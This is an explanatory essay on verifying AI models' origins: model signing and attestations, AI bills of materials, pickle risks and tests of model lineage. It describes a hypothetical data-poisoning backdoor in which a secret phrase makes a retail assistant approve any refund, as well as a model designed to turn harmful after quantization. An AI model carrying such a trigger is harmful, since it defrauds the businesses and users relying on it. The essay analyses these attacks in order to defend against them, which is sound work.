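On a hub, a model's name can change owners. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), which reports Unit 42's research on abandoned Hugging Face accounts, gives the example of an imaginary company, DentalAI, that publishes a model for finding cavities. If DentalAI deletes its account, requests for the model fail until someone else registers the name, so users have a chance to notice the deletion.

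A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working. If the buyer then deletes the old account and a stranger claims its name, the redirect stops working, and programs that still use the old name receive the stranger's model without interruption.

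Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. They also took over abandoned names and showed that Google's and Microsoft's model platforms would run the files they uploaded. Kaggle, which copies many models from Hugging Face, offered vulnerable ones too, so a user could be at risk without visiting Hugging Face. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose original accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment.

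The main advice to programmers is to pin each model to a hash. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which is a folder with a recorded history. Every saved state of the folder has a hash that depends on its contents and history. A program that requests a model by name and hash gets that exact state or an error. A stranger can register a model's old name, but can't in practice produce different files with the same hash.

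Pinning doesn't keep the original files available, so Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that organisations scan important models and store their own copies. Pinning also blocks the developer's fixes until someone updates the hash. An endpoint's customer can't pin a model this way, because a snapshot is only another name. If a stranger already controlled the account when the programmer chose the hash, pinning would preserve the stranger's model, so the programmer also needs evidence of who published the file.

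## Signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A digital signature can supply that evidence because it links a file to the person or company that signed it. Security engineers use signatures with bills of materials and with attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made or what it can do. Industry groups have been adapting all three from ordinary software to models.

### Signing a model

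*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. To sign the shop's model, the small firm that fine-tuned it would run a program that computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the firm doesn't have to alter the model, and the method works for any model format.

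*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues that one signature should cover the whole manifest. If each file were signed separately, someone could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. The manifest still has a separate hash for each file, so a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

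The firm can sign with a secret key that it keeps for years, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models in the firm's name. Sigstore, a collection of free signing tools and services, uses short-lived keys instead. An employee logs in with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a newly created key to that account. The signing program signs the manifest, deletes the key and records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, so the log entry or a trusted timestamp has to show that the firm signed while it was valid. The firm can also watch the log for signatures that others have made in its name.

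Before loading the model, the host runs a program that checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the manifest. According to the program's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the host has to specify whose signature it expects. A stranger who takes over DentalAI's abandoned name can also produce a valid signature. It should carry a different identity, but a host that accepts any valid signature won't detect the difference. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files after the download.

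The signing system can itself have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, a security company's post from December 3, 2026, describes one that let an attacker with a single stolen login token sign files indefinitely. In Ed25519, a common signature scheme, a signature consists of a point *R* on a curve and a number *S*, and it is valid if

*S*·*B* = *R* + *k*·*A*

where *B* is a fixed point, *A* is the signer's public key and *k* is a number computed partly from the message. Sigstore accepted a public key that behaves like zero. With that key, *k*·*A* vanishes and the equation becomes *S*·*B* = *R*, which doesn't involve the message at all, so one signature fits every file. A timestamp from the certificate's ten minutes would fit too, because the signature never changes. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day.

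A more common weakness is an incomplete manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration as editable code. An attacker can then change the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole folder prevents this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

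As of late 2026, adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models, but calls model signing experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break users' software. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, using each uploader's Kaggle account as the signing identity.

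Automatic signing is convenient, but users have to trust the hub to identify the signer. Under Kaggle's arrangement, an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could presumably sign a model in an uploader's name, although the public log would contain the evidence. This possibility conflicts with CoSAI's statement that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. Someone with a stolen uploader account could likewise sign models as that uploader. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes this weakness in ordinary software, where a registry gives a release uploaded with a stolen token the same signature as a genuine one.

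### Attestations

A basic signature covers only the list of hashes. An attestation adds a statement about the files. Many attestations use in-toto, a format that combines the files' hashes, the type of statement and the statement itself. The author signs the hashes together with the statement, so comparing hashes will show whether someone has attached the statement to a different model.

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework includes a specification for provenance attestations, which name the source repository, the exact version of the source and the automated process that built the program. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent would name the training code, the data and the base model. The developers of the model-signing software have a separate project that produces SLSA provenance for models made with GitHub's build service or on Google Cloud.

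CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and properties (it got this score on this test). Every claim includes its maker's identity. Users decide whose claims to trust and can stop trusting anyone found to have made a false one. CoSAI expects organisations to begin with plain signatures, then link each derivative's signature to its parent's, and eventually add detailed statements that software can check against company policy. It also advises developers to sign a model both when training ends and when they publish it, because an insider could alter it in between.

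If the small firm signs a claim that its model scored 92% on a test, the signature proves that the firm reported the score, not that anyone else would get it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That seems wrong, since a valid signature on a faulty model is evidence that the producer released it.

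*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a check that a model must pass before a company trains it further or deploys it. The model comes with two sets of claims. Training claims describe the data, code, software, settings, hardware and logs of the training run. Release claims cover the model's identity and file format, any code in the folder, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. The producer signs the training claims and the model's hash, and supplies the release claims as a bill of materials with supporting evidence. Some training details, including the settings, appear only as hashes, so the public can't read them, but an auditor who later receives the settings can confirm that they match.

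The checkpoint allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. In the proposal's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code. The checkpoint quarantines the model and records what is missing. A company with a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software, can load the model there and block it if it tries to start other programs or contact the internet.

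The proposal is four pages long and reports no test results. The planned tests would try the checkpoint on a known type of attack on software packages, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would also measure delays, false alarms and whether the records help people decide what to do. Coverage means the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one rule. A checkpoint that quarantined every model would score very well on coverage, so the false-alarm rate will matter just as much.

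Simpler checks already exist. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that rejected a validly signed model because its bill of materials listed an unacceptable licence.

### From the signed model to the quantized copy

A developer's signature covers the weights the developer released, but many people run a quantized copy that someone else made. Whoever made the copy can sign it too, but that signature shows only who made it. To confirm that the copy came from the signed original, an outsider has to repeat the quantization and get the same file.

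Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied how often this is possible for GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. They write the quantized copy as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *W* is the original weights and *θ* is the recipe, such as how many bits to use for each part of the model. *C* is a set of measurements that indicate which weights need the most accuracy, and *M* is the tokenizer, chat template and other small components. *E* is the computing environment, including the processor and compiler settings. The environment matters because the quantizing program searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks.

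Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 had suitable files. None recorded all the information an outsider would need. The GGUF format has no field for the computing environment.

Quantized model files are hard to reproduce mostly because their publishers don't record exactly how they made them. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on x86 processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers used that setting and disclosed their other inputs, outsiders could check the quantization much as they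 check a reproducible software build.

### Bills of materials for AI

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates the US guidance on SBOMs, applies to AI software but adds no elements specific to it. For those, it refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other G7 countries issued that guidance jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission. It contains 50 elements in seven groups:

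| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| The bill of materials itself | Author, version, format name, format version, author's signature, tool name, tool version, stage at which the author generated it, timestamp, dependency relationships |
| The AI system | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application |
| Models | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
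| Datasets | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationships, licence |
| Infrastructure | Software, hardware |
| Security | Controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy information, references to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Security metrics, operational performance |

The guidance describes its elements as "not mandatory" and creates no requirements or standards, although laws such as the EU AI Act may require some of the same information, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

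It also leaves the technical format open. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a name, version, hashes and licence. Its model card covers the architecture, training data, test results and limitations, and its "pedigree" field can list the model's ancestors. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile with fields for the type of model, training, settings, test metrics, limitations, safety risks and energy use. It describes datasets separately and links them to a model through relationships such as "trained on".

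For the shop's fine-tuned model, part of an entry based on the G7 elements might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Returns Helper 1.2 |
| Model producer | Fernleaf AI |
| Model hash value | 9f3c…e1a7 (SHA-256, weights file) |
| Model description | Answers customers' questions about returns. English only. Fine-tuned from Orchard-8B, revision 41be…, weights hash 77d0…b25c |
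| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Dataset provenance | 40,000 customer-service conversations from three retailers, with names removed |
| Model licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Author's signature | Signed by Fernleaf AI |

The base model appears under "Model description", where the G7 guidance puts a model's lineage, abilities and limitations. The guidance lists the predecessor as something to include but doesn't specifically list its hash. Fernleaf could therefore write just "fine-tuned from Orchard-8B", and a reader wouldn't know which revision Fernleaf had used.

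*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that bills of materials for Hugging Face models often lacked information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact. The study used an automatic tool to generate them for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every bill of materials had the required basic fields, because the tool creates that structure.

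The tool takes its information from the model's page and files, so if a publisher names the wrong base model, the bill of materials is likely to repeat the error. Another tool, AIBoMGen, records the datasets, software environment and hashes during training and signs the result. This leaves less room for mistakes, but only the company doing the training can use it. CISA notes that a signature on a bill of materials shows that nobody has altered it since its author signed it. The signature doesn't show that the contents are accurate or complete. CISA also asks authors to state whether they don't know a missing item or are withholding it.

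### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that loads them. Many developers used to save models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can call other functions, so an attacker can add an instruction that downloads a malicious program. The attack happens when the user loads the file, before anyone types a prompt, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

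Safer formats leave out the executable instructions that pickle files can contain. Hugging Face developed one, safetensors, in 2022, and it replaced pickle as the default the next year, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A safetensors file begins with the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves, so the loading software only has to copy the numbers into memory. Loading a model can still run malicious code if its folder also contains Python code that the user allows to run, or a pickle version that the software loads instead.

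Scanners such as ModelScan inspect model files for signs of malicious code without running it. Attackers can disguise the code, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a file is safe. Loading the file in a sandbox may reveal what a scanner missed.

Malicious code in a model file is the part of the problem most like ordinary software. The code is in a specific place where an engineer can read it, and removing it leaves the weights unchanged. A company can also refuse to load pickle files. But a safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor in its weights, and a scanner that looks for code won't find it.

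### What each record proves

A matching hash can't show that a file was ever the right one, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, and the other records have limits too:

| Record | What it proves if it passes the check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same one that someone hashed earlier | Who made it and whether it was safe |
| Signature | Someone who controlled a certain key or account signed these exact files | Whether that person was entitled to, and how the model behaves |
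| Log entry | Someone publicly recorded the signature at a certain time | Whether the account's owner noticed |
| Provenance attestation | The signer stated that this process and these inputs produced the model | Whether the statement is true and the inputs were safe |
| Test-score attestation | The signer reported this score for this model | Whether the score is right, and how the model answers other prompts |
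| Signed bill of materials | The author listed these components | Whether the list is accurate and complete |
| Clean scan | The scanner recognised nothing malicious | Disguised code and anything in the weights |

Suppose an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data for Orchard-8B. The model behaves normally unless a message contains a secret phrase, in which case it approves any refund. The developer, unaware of this, signs the model. Fernleaf verifies the signature, scans the files and fine-tunes the model on honest data, but the defect survives, as planted defects can. Fernleaf then signs Returns Helper and publishes a complete bill of materials that names the exact base model, and the host checks everything again.

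The shop still gives refunds to anyone who knows the phrase, even though every hash matches, every signature comes from the right company and every statement in the documents is true. Better documentation wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody lied or left anything out. A signed test score would have helped only if a tester happened to try the phrase. Google says that signing and checking at every step lets users trust a model, assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. This attack could succeed even if that assumption held, because the attacker changed the data without tampering with the machines.

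Quantization can produce a similar failure. Liu and Tsai discuss an existing attack that uses a full-precision model designed to behave well until someone quantizes it, when the rounding brings out harmful behaviour. An honest quantizer who follows the published recipe produces a harmful copy, and an outsider who repeats the process gets an identical file. Liu and Tsai state that their method can't detect this attack.

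### Tracing and recall

Defenders of these records reply that much of their value comes after someone discovers a problem. Suppose a researcher finds the secret phrase and publishes the hash of the defective Orchard-8B weights. The host searches its bills of materials, finds that Returns Helper came from those weights and stops serving it. The shop stops losing money, though it may have no assistant for a few days.

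A company with thousands of models can use a tool such as GUAC, which combines bills of materials and attestations into a searchable map of what depends on what. In OpenSSF's case study, Mihai Maruseac of Google says that if all claims about AI systems were tamper-proof and tied to identities, people could "inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents". Such records would have made it easier to find the models trained on LAION-5B.

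This is a good reason to keep records, even though they would not have stopped the attack. But someone has to discover the defect first, and until then a valid signature may make users less suspicious. A recall also can't remove copies already downloaded. The developer of Orchard-8B may not know who has built on it, so the people with records have to search or share them. Each derivative they find then needs its own test, because further training may have removed the defect.

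The search also depends on whoever modifies a model naming its parent, preferably by hash. If Fernleaf had left Orchard-8B out of its bill of materials, Returns Helper would not appear in the results. Someone would have to recognise the link to Orchard-8B from the model's weights or answers.

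## Derivatives: what counts as descent and how to test for it

In March 2026, Anysphere, the company that makes the Cursor coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Its announcement didn't mention that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outside developer noticed Kimi's name in an identifier that Anysphere had left visible, and the company then acknowledged the connection. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, notes that Anysphere's technical report describes Composer 2 as Kimi K2.5 with further training on code. Anysphere named the base model of Composer 2.5 at launch.

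The developer identified Kimi as Composer 2's parent from the internal name Anysphere had given the model. If Anysphere had chosen a different name, an outsider would have needed some way to recognise Kimi from the model itself.

Derivatives are common on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined 1.86 million models there and built family trees linking fine-tuned models to their declared parents. The trees vary widely in size, and some are very large. Licences also changed from parent to child, often to more permissive terms than the parent's licence allowed.

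Such trees can include only the parents that publishers choose to name. Hugging Face had more than two million models by April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), and publishers can falsify a model's documentation or remove details from it. A model's page may claim that a developer trained it from scratch when it is a modified copy of someone else's model.

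### A definition of descent

People have to agree on what a parent model is before they can say whether a publisher has hidden one. The networking and security company Cisco proposed a definition in its Model Provenance Constitution, released in April 2026. Under that definition, two models are related if and only if there is a "causal chain of weight derivation" between them.

A fine-tune descends from its base model, and a quantized copy descends from the original. Descent can span several steps, so a quantized copy of a fine-tune also descends from the base model. Two models are not related just because they share a tokenizer, training data, benchmark scores or an architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together).

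Under the Constitution, a claim of descent needs official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Models don't have passports*). Statistical similarity between the weights is not enough on its own. When the proof is unclear, the default is no link, according to Particle.news' *Cisco Releases Open-Source Toolkit and Constitution to Verify AI Model Lineage*. This default protects developers from false accusations, but it also benefits a publisher who hides a model's parent and leaves no clear evidence.

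Merges are easy to classify under this definition. The simplest merge averages the weights of two models, so a weight that is 0.30 in one parent and 0.10 in the other becomes 0.20 in the merged model, which descends from both. It would still descend from both if the modifier took 99% of each weight from one parent and 1% from the other, because descent under the Constitution has no degrees. A company tracing a fault would probably also want to know the proportions.

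Distillation is harder to classify. In formal distillation, as engineers usually use the term, a developer trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Under the Constitution, that student is a descendant of the teacher, but a student trained on synthetic data, such as a million answers written by the teacher, is not.

A critic could object that the two methods train the student towards the same target. In formal distillation, the developer's software tries to minimise

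−Σ *P*(*y*) log *Q*(*y*)

where *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token *y*, and the sum covers every token. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "bird" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Using natural logarithms, the total is 0.94.

A developer training on synthetic data has only the words that the teacher produced. For each word, the software computes −log *Q*(*y*), a penalty that is larger when the student gave the word a lower probability. Out of 100 words, about 60 will be "cat", 30 "dog" and 10 "bird", so the average penalty is again about 0.94. Synthetic data is a noisier signal because the words are chosen at random. The difference shrinks with enough text, yet only one of the two students counts as a descendant.

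Another critic could object to linking distilled models to their teachers at all. A student can start from its own random weights and receive none of the teacher's, so on this view a definition centred on weights should treat both students as unrelated to the teacher.

It would be impractical to count a model as a descendant of every model whose text it learned from. Text written by popular models is all over the internet, and new models learn from it whether or not their developers intend this. Most recent models would therefore descend from the same few ancestors, and someone searching for the relatives of a defective model would get a uselessly long list. But this reason doesn't apply to a developer who deliberately collects a million answers from one known model. That developer could record the teacher's name as easily as one who uses formal distillation.

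Chang and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping separate records of a model's weight provenance, the history of its data, and what they call "model-mediated training influence", which covers models that wrote training examples or judged the student's answers. They also record separately who published a model, who hosts or can update it, and how it behaves. A teacher model that supplied synthetic data would therefore appear in a full record of the student's supply chain, but not in its ancestry. They write that the Constitution "currently" excludes such teachers, so Cisco may still change that.

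Shared architecture alone does not count as descent, and this is the least controversial exclusion. Two developers can follow the same published design, start from different random weights and train models that share no learned weights. The models might still share a fault if both developers used the same defective tokenizer or buggy training code. A bill of materials can list the tokenizer and training code as components without listing either model as the other's parent.

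### Testing the weights

Training from scratch usually starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the parent model's weights and often changes each one only slightly. The child's weights can therefore remain recognisably similar to the parent's even if someone renames the model.

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit looks for these traces. Cisco compares it to a DNA test in its announcement, *Model Provenance Kit*. The program first screens the two models' architectures, then combines five measurements computed from their weights into an identity score. It scores the tokenizers' structure and vocabulary overlap separately and leaves that result out of the identity score, because unrelated models can use the same tokenizer.

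According to Particle.news' *Cisco launches open source toolkit to verify AI model lineage*, the Kit classified 96.4% of 111 test pairs correctly. It missed four related pairs, in which the modifier had used extreme distillation or made major changes to the model's structure. The F1 score, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 0.963. Its formula is

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*)

where *T* is the number of related pairs found, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of misses. Four errors out of 111 give 96.4% accuracy, so the misses were the only errors and *F* was 0. An F1 score of 0.963 then means that *T* was 52. The Kit therefore found 52 of 56 related pairs, or 93%, and raised no false alarms on the other 55.

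Fifty-five pairs are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for large searches. A test that wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 55 right. The Kit launched with fingerprints of about 150 models. If its false-alarm rate were only 1%, a user who compared an unrelated model with all 150 would get one or two false matches on average. Chang and colleagues warn that the Kit's similarity scores are not calibrated probabilities, so users can't tell from them how often a match would occur by chance, as a DNA laboratory can estimate for its matches.

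*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does give such a probability. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two models started training from independent random weights.

The test relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of small units in a model's layers. An engineer can renumber the units, moving their weights to match, without changing any of the model's answers. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no special connection to unit 17 in another model that started independently. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, though, the two units usually still resemble each other.

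In a simple version of the test, an engineer measures how similar the two models' weights are, unit by unit. The engineer then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If *r* of *n* shuffled copies are at least as similar to the other model as the original was, the p-value is

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If the original beats all of 99 shuffled copies, *p* is 1/100. A result this extreme would occur at most 1% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. This limit holds whatever data the developers used, so training two independent models on the same text doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

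Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 open-weight models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. The tests still worked when someone had fine-tuned one of the models on a lot of text. A search across more models needs a lower p-value threshold. Someone who compared a model with two million unrelated ones and counted every p-value below 0.01 as a match would expect about 20,000 false matches.

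These exact p-values depend on assumptions about the models' architecture and training, and a dishonest publisher can defeat the test by renumbering the units of a copied model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which first matches the two models' units by comparing how they respond to inputs. It still detected descent after such changes, and even after individual layers were retrained from scratch. It could also identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. Its scores are not exact p-values, although they behaved like p-values in the experiments.

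A positive result from either test shows that two models are not independent. It doesn't show which came first, or whether they are parent and child or two children of the same base model. Determining that requires release dates and documents.

### Testing the answers

Anysphere sells access to Composer 2 without publishing its weights, so people outside the company and its suppliers could not have used these tests on the model and have to work from its answers instead.

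In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test of whether one model descends from another. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected child, the alleged parent and a group of unrelated models, and counts how often their next tokens agree. The null hypothesis is that the suspected child agrees with the alleged parent no more often than with the unrelated models. For example, 62% agreement with the alleged parent and at most 45% with any unrelated model would be evidence of descent, provided the tester used enough prompts to make chance an unlikely explanation.

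On two collections totalling more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95%, so 5–10% of the models it identified as derivatives were not. Its recall was 80–90%, so it missed 10–20% of the real derivatives. Precision would fall in a search where true derivatives were rarer than in these collections. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion, so it is uncertain how well these rates would apply to models that large.

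The test also can't distinguish descent from training on synthetic data, as the Constitution does. A model trained on a million of Kimi's answers might agree with Kimi unusually often, even though neither company had used the other's weights.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's training data. Models tend to memorise text from late in their training better than text from earlier. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model made independently should show no bias towards texts that came later in that order. The null hypothesis is that the suspected model is independent of the shuffled training run.

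The tester estimates the probability the suspected model assigns to each of the developer's training texts, then checks whether texts used later in training get higher probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training data. In all but six cases the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. The method is powerful, but it needs a record of the training order, which most developers keep private, and access to probabilities, which many endpoints no longer provide.

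### What NVIDIA's models have in common with Alibaba's

The study by Chang and colleagues is a joint project of Cisco and VAIL, which makes its own model fingerprints. They asked whether signs of a parent model are still detectable after another company has trained it further and released it under a new name. To test this, they needed derivatives whose parents were already known.

NVIDIA's Nemotron family suited a test of descent because its models have different bases and NVIDIA's documentation names each one. NVIDIA made some of the models from the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, some from Meta's Llama, and some from its own weights.

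Chang and colleagues compared these models with two catalogues of mostly open-weight models. Cisco's contains 184 models, which the researchers ranked by similarity using the Kit's identity score. VAIL's contains 1,159, and VAIL compares models by their behaviour. It feeds each model a fixed set of tokens and fits a linear approximation to the raw scores the model gives possible next tokens. It then reduces that approximation to a list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints.

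For every Nemotron model, the researchers found its nearest neighbours, the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue and the 100 most similar in VAIL's. These neighbourhoods cover about the same share of each catalogue, a little over 8%. They then counted how many of the neighbours were Qwen models:

| Base weights of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, Cisco's method | Average Qwen share, VAIL's method |
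|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

A family with many models in the catalogue will fill many places in any neighbourhood, so Chang and colleagues divide its share of the neighbours by its share of the catalogue. If a Nemotron model's 100 neighbours in VAIL's catalogue were chosen at random, about 15 would be Qwen models. The Nemotron models made from Qwen had 28 on average, so Qwen models appeared 1.89 times as often as chance would predict (28.1% divided by 14.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.53 to 2.24). Cisco's figure was 1.74, with an interval of 1.46 to 2.02.

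Google's and Meta's models have no documented Qwen ancestors. In VAIL's catalogue, Qwen models appeared near Google's models exactly as often as chance would predict, and near Meta's 0.15 times as often. The large number of Qwen models therefore doesn't by itself explain the Nemotron result.

The researchers also tested whether the order in the table (Qwen, then NVIDIA, then Llama) could be due to chance. They randomly reassigned the Nemotron models' base-weight labels 100,000 times, keeping each model's Qwen share fixed, and calculated *p* with the same formula as in the shuffling test above. For Cisco's method, *p* was 0.00001, meaning none of the random assignments fitted the predicted order as well as the real labels did. For VAIL's, *p* was 0.00002, meaning one did.

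These averages are good evidence that a parent leaves detectable traces, but they don't establish an individual model's ancestry. Under VAIL's method, Qwen models made up between 0% and 54% of the 100 nearest neighbours of documented Qwen derivatives, and between 1% and 38% of those of models with NVIDIA's own weights. A new model with a share of 30% could belong to either group.

Models can also be similar for reasons other than inherited weights, such as common training data, the same teacher or similar training goals. The models with NVIDIA's own weights may be an example. By Cisco's method, they had about as many Qwen neighbours as expected by chance, but by VAIL's they had 1.37 times as many. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training data, so VAIL's method may be detecting influence that the Constitution doesn't count as descent. Chang and colleagues consider this possible but can't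 separate it from differences between the catalogues and methods, and VAIL's sample includes only ten models with NVIDIA's own weights.

The study has other limits. Each catalogue is a selection of models, so the figure of 1.89 describes only its own catalogue, not open-weight models in general. Several Nemotron models are variants of one another, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals show. The labels rely on public documents that may be wrong or incomplete. For all Nemotron models together, Cisco's figure was only 1.27, and its interval of 0.99 to 1.56 includes the possibility of no effect.

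Most importantly, NVIDIA openly named the parent models. The study doesn't test the methods on models that a publisher has deliberately altered to hide their origin, which is when a buyer would need them most.

### Chinese models in American products

Undisclosed parent models have become a political question in the United States. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

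US lawmakers found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash engineers tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese companies. The company put 25 Chinese model families into use, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most other uses almost immediately.

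Anysphere's case was different because the Chinese model was part of a product under the company's own name. The committees say Composer 2's origin became public only through the outside developer. Anysphere told them it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no timetable.

The committees found such use hard to track because it leaves few commercial records. A company can download a model without signing a contract or paying its developer, and Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had not paid them. Spending on routers is also an incomplete measure. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that 60% of American requests in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.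 The committees warn that router figures could "drastically understate" use because they exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

Downloads are another imperfect measure of adoption. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the committees' finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model hub over the preceding year. But a company might download a model once and use it to answer millions of questions, while a student's script might download the same model every night. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, calls adoption "inherently hard" to measure.

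Someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without naming the original. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that tracing these derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment". They contrast models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers could at least find and remove.

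Under the heading "Know What Is Running", the committees recommend a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials, so that buyers can identify the models behind a product and trace where they came from. They also propose systematic evaluations of Chinese models. Elsewhere they recommend keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

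Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from a bill of materials if Anysphere had filled it in honestly. The tests described above could help an investigator check the entry, but the investigator would need access to the weights or suitable access to the endpoint. A provenance standard would also have to define descent. The committees say Chinese developers ran "distillation" campaigns, using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Under Cisco's Constitution, training on those answers alone wouldn't make a Chinese model a descendant of an American one. A standard that adopted Cisco's definition would therefore omit one of the connections that concern the committees most.

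### Country of origin as a measure of risk

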